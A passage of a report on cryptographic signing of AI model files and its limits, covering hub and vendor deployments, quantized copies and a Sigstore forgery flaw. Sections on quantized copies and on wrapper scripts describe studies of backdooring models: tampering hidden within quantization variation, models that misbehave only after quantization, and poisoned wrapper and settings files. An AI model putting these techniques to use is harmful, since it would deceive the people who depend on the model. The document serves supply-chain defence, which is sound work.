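| Kaggle, prototype in 2025 | Models, during upload | Temporary Sigstore key for the uploader's account | Yes | Kaggle, and any consumer who wants to |
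| IBM Granite 4.0 to 4.2 | Models on Hugging Face | Temporary Sigstore key for an IBM account | Yes | The consumer |
| IBM Granite 5.0 onwards | Granite models | IBM key with a certificate under DigiCert's root | Not part of the check | The consumer |
| Red Hat's signing tools, 2026 | Customers' models | Usually a temporary key from a private Sigstore | No, the company keeps its own log | The customer, by command or in its cluster |

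NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes a "Signed" badge on the model's page and a matching column in the company's command-line catalog. Its example is a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but gives no evidence from Meta about what happened to them earlier.

Users check an NGC model with the open-source tool and NVIDIA's certificate, which NVIDIA tells them to download from NGC itself. An intruder who controlled NGC could therefore replace the model, the signature and the certificate, and the check would still succeed for a first-time user. A user who had saved the real certificate earlier would notice the change. Publishing the certificate's fingerprint on a separate site would help first-time users notice it too.

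Kaggle's experiment followed the position paper most closely. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), publishers uploaded models as usual while the hub signed them in the background with the uploader's Kaggle identity. Access rules determined who could sign for an organisation. Kaggle verified the signature and displayed the result, and users could repeat the check in an online notebook or on their own computers. The details of the case study describe a "prototyped implementation" and an experiment, although its headline and introduction suggest a finished service. It is unclear whether Kaggle ever made this a regular feature.

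IBM began signing its Granite language models with version 4.0 in October 2025. Soule and Bergmann announced in *IBM Granite 4.0* that every 4.0 checkpoint on Hugging Face came with a model.sig file. To verify a checkpoint, users ran a command that specified the signer's expected IBM email address, as confirmed by IBM's own login service. The command used Sigstore's public service, so it also checked for an entry in the public log.

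In April 2026 IBM still described only the Sigstore check. By November, according to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, that check applied to Granite 4.2 and earlier, while models from 5.0 onwards used certificates under a root from DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. IBM doesn't explain the switch there, and still calls model signing an experimental feature.

The new procedure makes the identity check easier to miss. The old command contained IBM's address and failed if anyone else had signed, while the new one contains only DigiCert's root certificate, which DigiCert also uses to vouch for other customers. The tool prints the fingerprints of the certificates it used, and the consumer has to compare them with three that IBM publishes. Someone who looks only for the success message could accept a model signed by another DigiCert customer.

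Hugging Face stores IBM's signature file like any other file. In 2025, project contributor ralphbean wrote in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named* that the hub had no feature for signing the models it receives, and that talks about one were on the OMS roadmap. There is no evidence that Hugging Face checks OMS signatures or displays the result, and IBM's instructions still leave the check to the consumer.

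It is also unclear whether other large publishers of open models, such as Meta, Mistral or Alibaba's Qwen team, use OMS. Maruseac and colleagues thank contributors from Meta and Microsoft, but their help with the standard does not show that either company signs its own models.

### Checking models before they run

A signature on a model hub protects only users who check it, so Red Hat has worked on making the check automatic. Its tool is for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a cluster of machines in units called pods. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an early version of the tool, called the model validation operator.

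1. An administrator records where the model and its signature are stored, and which identity and login provider to expect.
2. A developer puts a label on each pod that will use the model.
3. When Kubernetes creates a labelled pod, the operator adds a small program that runs first and verifies the model.
4. If the check succeeds, the main program starts. If it fails, the pod does not start.

This settles identity once for everyone who uses the cluster. However, the operator ignores pods without the label, and adding the label to a running pod has no effect until someone recreates the pod. A company that wants every model checked therefore needs a separate rule requiring the label.

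Red Hat's release notice for the operator, *RHSA 2026:50911* (2026), still listed it as a Technology Preview in August 2026. Red Hat does not recommend Technology Previews for production (*Chapter 2. Technology previews*). In April, Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:8437* (2026) had already announced the general release of the command-line tool for signing and verifying. The tool works with a customer's private Sigstore, according to Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:50904* (2026), so the resulting log entries are not public by default.

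Red Hat has been slower to sign the models it distributes itself. Its instructions for verifying its Granite container images use Red Hat's general product key and a Sigstore tool for containers, not an OMS file. In March 2026, the choice of signing technology was still an open question in *Implement Model Signing and Security Process*, Red Hat's work ticket for the models it repackages.

### From signatures to signed provenance

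CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim about a model. An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim covers anything else, such as a benchmark score. A signature proves only who made the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, consumers can stop trusting that signer.

The guide also sets out three levels of maturity for organisations that adopt signing:

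- **Basic artifact integrity.** The publisher signs the finished files, as NVIDIA and IBM do. A consumer can detect changes and identify the signer.
- **Signature chaining and lineage.** Signatures link a model to the things it was made from. A company that fine-tunes Granite would sign its own version and point to IBM's signature on the original, so that a later user could follow the chain back.
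- **Structured attestations and policy.** Signed records describe the training process and the model's properties, and software enforces rules about them. A cluster could then refuse any model trained on a forbidden dataset.

The documented deployments are at the first level. CoSAI left support for signed provenance to "future releases" of the library. A separate project can produce SLSA provenance for models trained on GitHub's or Google's build services. NVIDIA's and IBM's verification instructions don't mention signed provenance, so users of their models still have to trust the publisher's claims about training data.

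Developers also disagree about where provenance should go. The June 2025 plan was to put it inside the OMS signature. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argued for keeping it in separate signed statements, because facts about a model accumulate after its release, such as when a security team scans it a month later or a customer tests it. If the original signature covered a shared file of such statements, adding a new one would change the file's hash and invalidate the signature.

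With separate statements, each party can sign its own and identify the model by a single root hash. But someone who copies the model to another hub can drop an unwelcome statement without invalidating the publisher's signature. In response, ralphbean says consumers should require certain statements from certain signers and reject any model that lacks them.

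## What signatures leave unchecked: studies and a Sigstore flaw, 2025 to 2026

An OMS signature covers the exact files a publisher signed, but many people run different files. Full-precision models are often too large for a personal computer, so users download a quantized copy, which usually comes from someone other than the original publisher.

### Quantized copies

Quantization rewrites a model's weight files, so the quantized copy has a different hash and the original signature can't be used to check it. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature only identifies them, and it would be just as valid if they had planted a backdoor during conversion. To link the copy to the original, a third party has to repeat the conversion from the signed weights and get a bit-for-bit identical file.

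Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested how often the published information allows this. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, the file format of the program llama.cpp, and dropped two that had no weight files. For each of the other 198, they looked for the source weights, the version of the conversion program, any calibration data, and the program's build environment, such as the compiler and type of processor.

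None of the 198 recorded all four. This is partly due to the test's design, because GGUF has no field for the build environment. The model cards didn't fully describe it either. Nineteen named the llama.cpp release, and one gave some of the build settings. The source weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 repositories. By comparison, more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a Linux distribution, can be rebuilt identically in its tests.

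The build environment matters because of how llama.cpp compresses weights. It divides them into small blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number, the code, which it multiplies by a scale shared across the block:

weight ≈ scale × code

For many formats, the program searches for the scale that gives the smallest rounding error. Some builds combine a multiplication and an addition into one step and round once, while others round twice. When two scales are almost equally good, this difference can change which one the program picks, and so change the block's codes. Two honest people can therefore convert the same weights and get different files.

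Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models. The model cards gave enough information to rebuild one file. Two settings were missing: whether the build combined the two arithmetic steps, and what precision the publisher had used for each part of the model, since a file labelled 4-bit often keeps some parts at higher precision. With both settings supplied, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86 processors and five on ARM.

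The file that failed on both processor types came from an older llama.cpp release that adapts its code to the processor it is built on. The other two failures on ARM involved blocks of zeros, which the two processor types encode differently. All four repositories belonged to one publisher, so the trial shows that exact rebuilding is feasible but not how often it would work across Hugging Face. Without the missing record, a verifier can still guess the environment and check whether the result matches. At least three of the 198 sampled files can be rebuilt this way.

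Liu and Tsai found that a verifier who accepts a near match leaves room for tampering. In a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker could hide about two million small random edits within the normal variation between builds. Liu and Tsai also made a targeted change that passed all three of their statistical tests and caused the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

Their remedy starts with a compiler setting that turns off the combined arithmetic step. This made the scale-search formats they tested identical on both processor types, and the loss of quality was too small to distinguish from chance. The setting was still not the default in September 2026. Publishers would also have to release their calibration file, because recalculating it from the same text gave slightly different values, which changed 141 of the 335 parts of one model.

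The converter would then sign a list of everything that went into the copy, including the hash of the original weights. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and post the results in a public log, so ordinary users would not need to. This would expose a dishonest converter but would not detect an attack built into the original model. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a full-precision model that misbehaves only after quantization, and repeating the conversion would reproduce the fault exactly.

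A simpler option is for the original publisher to make and sign the quantized copies. Consumers would still have to trust the conversion, but they would rely on one party instead of two.

### Templates, settings and wrapper scripts

A model also needs files that control how a program uses it. A template arranges the user's question into a prompt, a settings file controls how the model generates text, and a wrapper script often connects the two and formats the reply. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, altered a wrapper and its settings file without changing the weights. Each altered file looked harmless on its own, but together they changed the model's reply before the user saw it. The researchers tried this with fifteen language and vision-language models. If a publisher signs only the weights, the signature remains valid after such a change.

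The best-hidden version of the attack needs a secret value that someone supplies when the program runs, so the attacker must have some influence over how the victim sets up the program, in addition to uploading the two files. Simpler versions that work through one file alone don't need the secret, but an inspector can find them more easily.

Signing the whole release, as OMS normally does, closes much of this gap, because the check fails if someone replaces a template or settings file. But wrappers often come from an example notebook or a separate software package, which needs its own signature. A malicious publisher can also sign a harmful wrapper along with the rest of the release. Arif and colleagues therefore propose a program that checks the wrapper while the model is in use and records its behaviour.

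### Missing claims about training data

Signed provenance requires publishers to make claims. An audit in February 2026 found that 7.1% of about 1.9 million models on Hugging Face declared their training datasets. The rest have no dataset claim to sign, and signing a model card with that field empty would prove only that the publisher left it empty.

Even when a publisher names a dataset, its contents may change later, so the name alone doesn't identify the exact data. The training-data commitment in the position paper would bind the publisher to specific contents without making them public, which could help publishers who stay silent to protect their data. It wouldn't help those who don't know what their model was trained on, as may happen when they fine-tune someone else's undocumented model.

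### Do developers check models?

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied what developers do with models that carry public warnings. They searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged, for example because loading the file could run hidden code. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in more than 21,000 places across over 5,000 code repositories. Developers had also used flagged models in 419 fine-tuned models, 185 software packages and more than 1,200 applications hosted on Hugging Face.

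People had downloaded one sentiment classifier more than 655,000 times despite its flag. It appeared in 449 code repositories, five of which shipped it inside container images for production use, and other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 new models.

Nguyen and colleagues studied how developers loaded such models in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files. They replaced each flagged model's name with a marker, turned the code into a graph of its structure and data flow, and used a program to find recurring patterns around the marker across files. None of the patterns contained a provenance check or any attempt to make the model safe. Developers often switched off security settings or relied on permissive defaults.

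The search for recurring patterns can miss a check that few developers use, and it cannot detect one made outside the code, such as a command run by hand. Developers who use flagged models may also be less careful than average, and many flagged files may be researchers' tests, like most of the payloads that JFrog found.

The lack of checks is unsurprising when so few models are signed, but it casts doubt on Arif and colleagues' premise that people routinely verify model weights. More signatures would not have stopped most of these uses, because a flagged model with a valid signature from its real publisher would pass a signature check. Developers would also need to look at the security warning. Nguyen and colleagues recommend safer defaults in the frameworks that load models, which would protect developers who never think about security.

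### Making the check automatic and cheap

The software that downloads a model onto a server could also check it automatically. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes this for KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes. When KServe starts a new copy of a model, a program called the storage initializer usually downloads the weights from a hub or cloud storage. KServe normally accepts whatever is downloaded, so it would use a replaced file.

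Red Hat's validation operator checks files after another program has put them in place. Kliukovkin proposes that the storage initializer check the files itself. It could compare them with a hash that an administrator recorded in advance. This would catch any change to the files, but the administrator would have to update the hash for every new version. The initializer could instead require an OMS signature from an approved identity or key, which would also allow new versions from the same signer.

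Hashing each piece of the file as it arrives adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, but if the initializer waits for the download to finish and reads everything again, it adds up to 53%. The design was still a proposal in July 2026. It checks the files only once, so another program with access to the same storage could change them afterwards.

Two research groups have addressed this later stage by moving the check to the GPU, the processor that runs the model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes a model as it loads into GPU memory and uses Sigstore-style signatures, which catches changes made on the user's own disk after the download. It also works with systems that send data straight from storage to the GPU, whereas ordinary hashing would require sending that data through main memory.

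Sentry was up to 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU for models and up to 180 times as fast for datasets. The gain is large partly because the CPU baseline was slow. Gan and Ghodsi report that a CPU needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters. The position paper's chunked method hashed a larger model in about a second, though on a powerful machine and probably with the file already in memory.

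One of Sentry's hashing methods suits training data, which developers often combine from several sources and shuffle. It hashes the items separately and adds up the results, so for two sets A and B with no items in common,

hash(A and B together) = hash(A) + hash(B)

A developer can add or remove part of a dataset and update the total without hashing the rest again.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, developed a similar system at Intel Labs. They estimate that checking a 100 GB model on a CPU can take several minutes, which adds up for a company that verifies dozens of models a day. They also want the hardware to prove that the check took place, since a compromised machine could falsely report success. That proof depends on secure connections between protected programs and GPUs, and they leave it to future hardware.

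Given these results and the position paper's timings, computational overhead is a weak explanation for the lack of checks. Hashing a model while downloading it adds almost no overhead and doesn't require a GPU.

### The Sigstore flaw of December 2026

All Sigstore checks assume that the signing service works correctly. On 3 December 2026 the security company Chainguard disclosed a flaw that let someone with one stolen login token forge valid signatures indefinitely. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, the company found the flaw with an AI-based testing tool that it sells. It reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for their Go, Rust and Python software the same day. Sigstore's public advisory, GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f, was online by 3 December.

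Sigstore's ten-minute certificates have usually expired by the time anyone checks them. Sigstore's *Trusted Time in Sigstore* explains that the consumer's software therefore needs evidence that the certificate was valid at signing. This evidence can be an entry in the Rekor log or a signed timestamp from a separate service.

The flaw arose from two features that were harmless on their own. Sigstore accepted a defective public key for which one fixed signature matches every possible file. An attacker with a stolen token could obtain a certificate for that key in the victim's name and get the signature timestamped within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. Because the signature never changed, the old timestamp would also apply to a file the attacker created months later.

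Short-lived certificates are meant to stop a thief from signing after losing access to the stolen account. The flaw undermined this protection by letting someone who had access only briefly keep signing afterward. Consumers need to update their verification software because old versions could still accept a certificate that an attacker obtained before the fix.

The flaw may have affected model signatures, but this is unconfirmed. Sigstore built version 1.0 of its model-signing library on its Python software, which was among the programs that needed a fix, so consumers who checked Sigstore-signed models were probably exposed. Their exposure also depends on whether the model library accepted timestamps as evidence of the signing time or relied on the log. NVIDIA's models and IBM's Granite models from version 5.0 onwards use the companies' own keys, so a stolen Sigstore login token would not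 have helped an attacker sign them.

### Replacing Sigstore's signature algorithm

By default, Sigstore uses ECDSA P-256, a signature algorithm based on elliptic curves. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key, and an attacker could then forge certificates in anyone's name. People may keep using signed files for decades, so they may still be relying on these signatures when the algorithm is no longer secure.

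*Sigstore & Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Sigstore, 2025) described the danger from quantum computers as not very worrying for ordinary users for now. Someone can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them in the future, but there is no equivalent attack on signatures. Regulated users have less time because a draft from the US standards agency would phase out current algorithms by 2030 and disallow them by 2035. US rules for national security systems also require quantum-resistant algorithms in new products from January 2027.

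For its first experiments, Sigstore chose ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant algorithm that the same agency standardised in 2024. The project planned to let users try it with their own keys first, then let companies test it in private copies of Sigstore. It would add ML-DSA to the public service only after a well-tested version was available in the standard cryptography library of Go, the programming language in which most of Sigstore is written.

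The security firm Trail of Bits has done much of the preparatory work. Its *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes how ECDSA was hard-coded into most of the system and how the firm made it replaceable. Users can now choose from a fixed list of approved combinations of signature algorithm and hash function. The choice comes from the user's settings and never from the signed file, because attackers have been able to turn off the signature check in other systems that let the file specify the algorithm. The firm also wrote a Go version of ML-DSA.

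The main practical difficulty is the size of quantum-resistant signatures. An ECDSA signature takes about 70 bytes, while the two versions of ML-DSA under consideration take 3,309 and 4,627. *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) compares three designs that Conner, a Red Hat engineer, built as demonstrations. The first adds a quantum-resistant signature to the log, the second adds one to every certificate, and the third groups certificates into a Merkle tree so that one signature covers a whole batch.

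| Design | Size of a signature bundle | Size in the log | Works with existing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore today | 6.5 KB | 1.7 KB | Yes |
| Extra signature on the log | 16.9 KB | 6.4 KB | Yes |
| Extra signature on every certificate | 43.6 KB | 19.3 KB | Yes |
| One signature per batch of certificates | 15.1 KB | 0.5 KB per certificate, in batches of 295 | No |

The first design leaves certificates open to forgery, although the log would reveal any forgery. The other two also protect certificates if combined with the first. In all three, the publisher still signs the file with a current algorithm, which has to be replaced separately.

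Even the largest bundle adds little to a model download, which already includes gigabytes of weights. Bundles put more load on the public log, which stores entries for all kinds of software. Batching solves this, but publishers would have to wait for a batch to fill, and every program that verifies signatures would need an update.

Hayden Blauzvern, a co-author of the position paper and Sigstore's community chair, favours a larger redesign. Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* describes a system built around the log, in which the consumer would need little more than a signed summary of the log to verify a file. Conner lists the choice of design and the timetable as open questions, and Blauzvern gives no date for the change.
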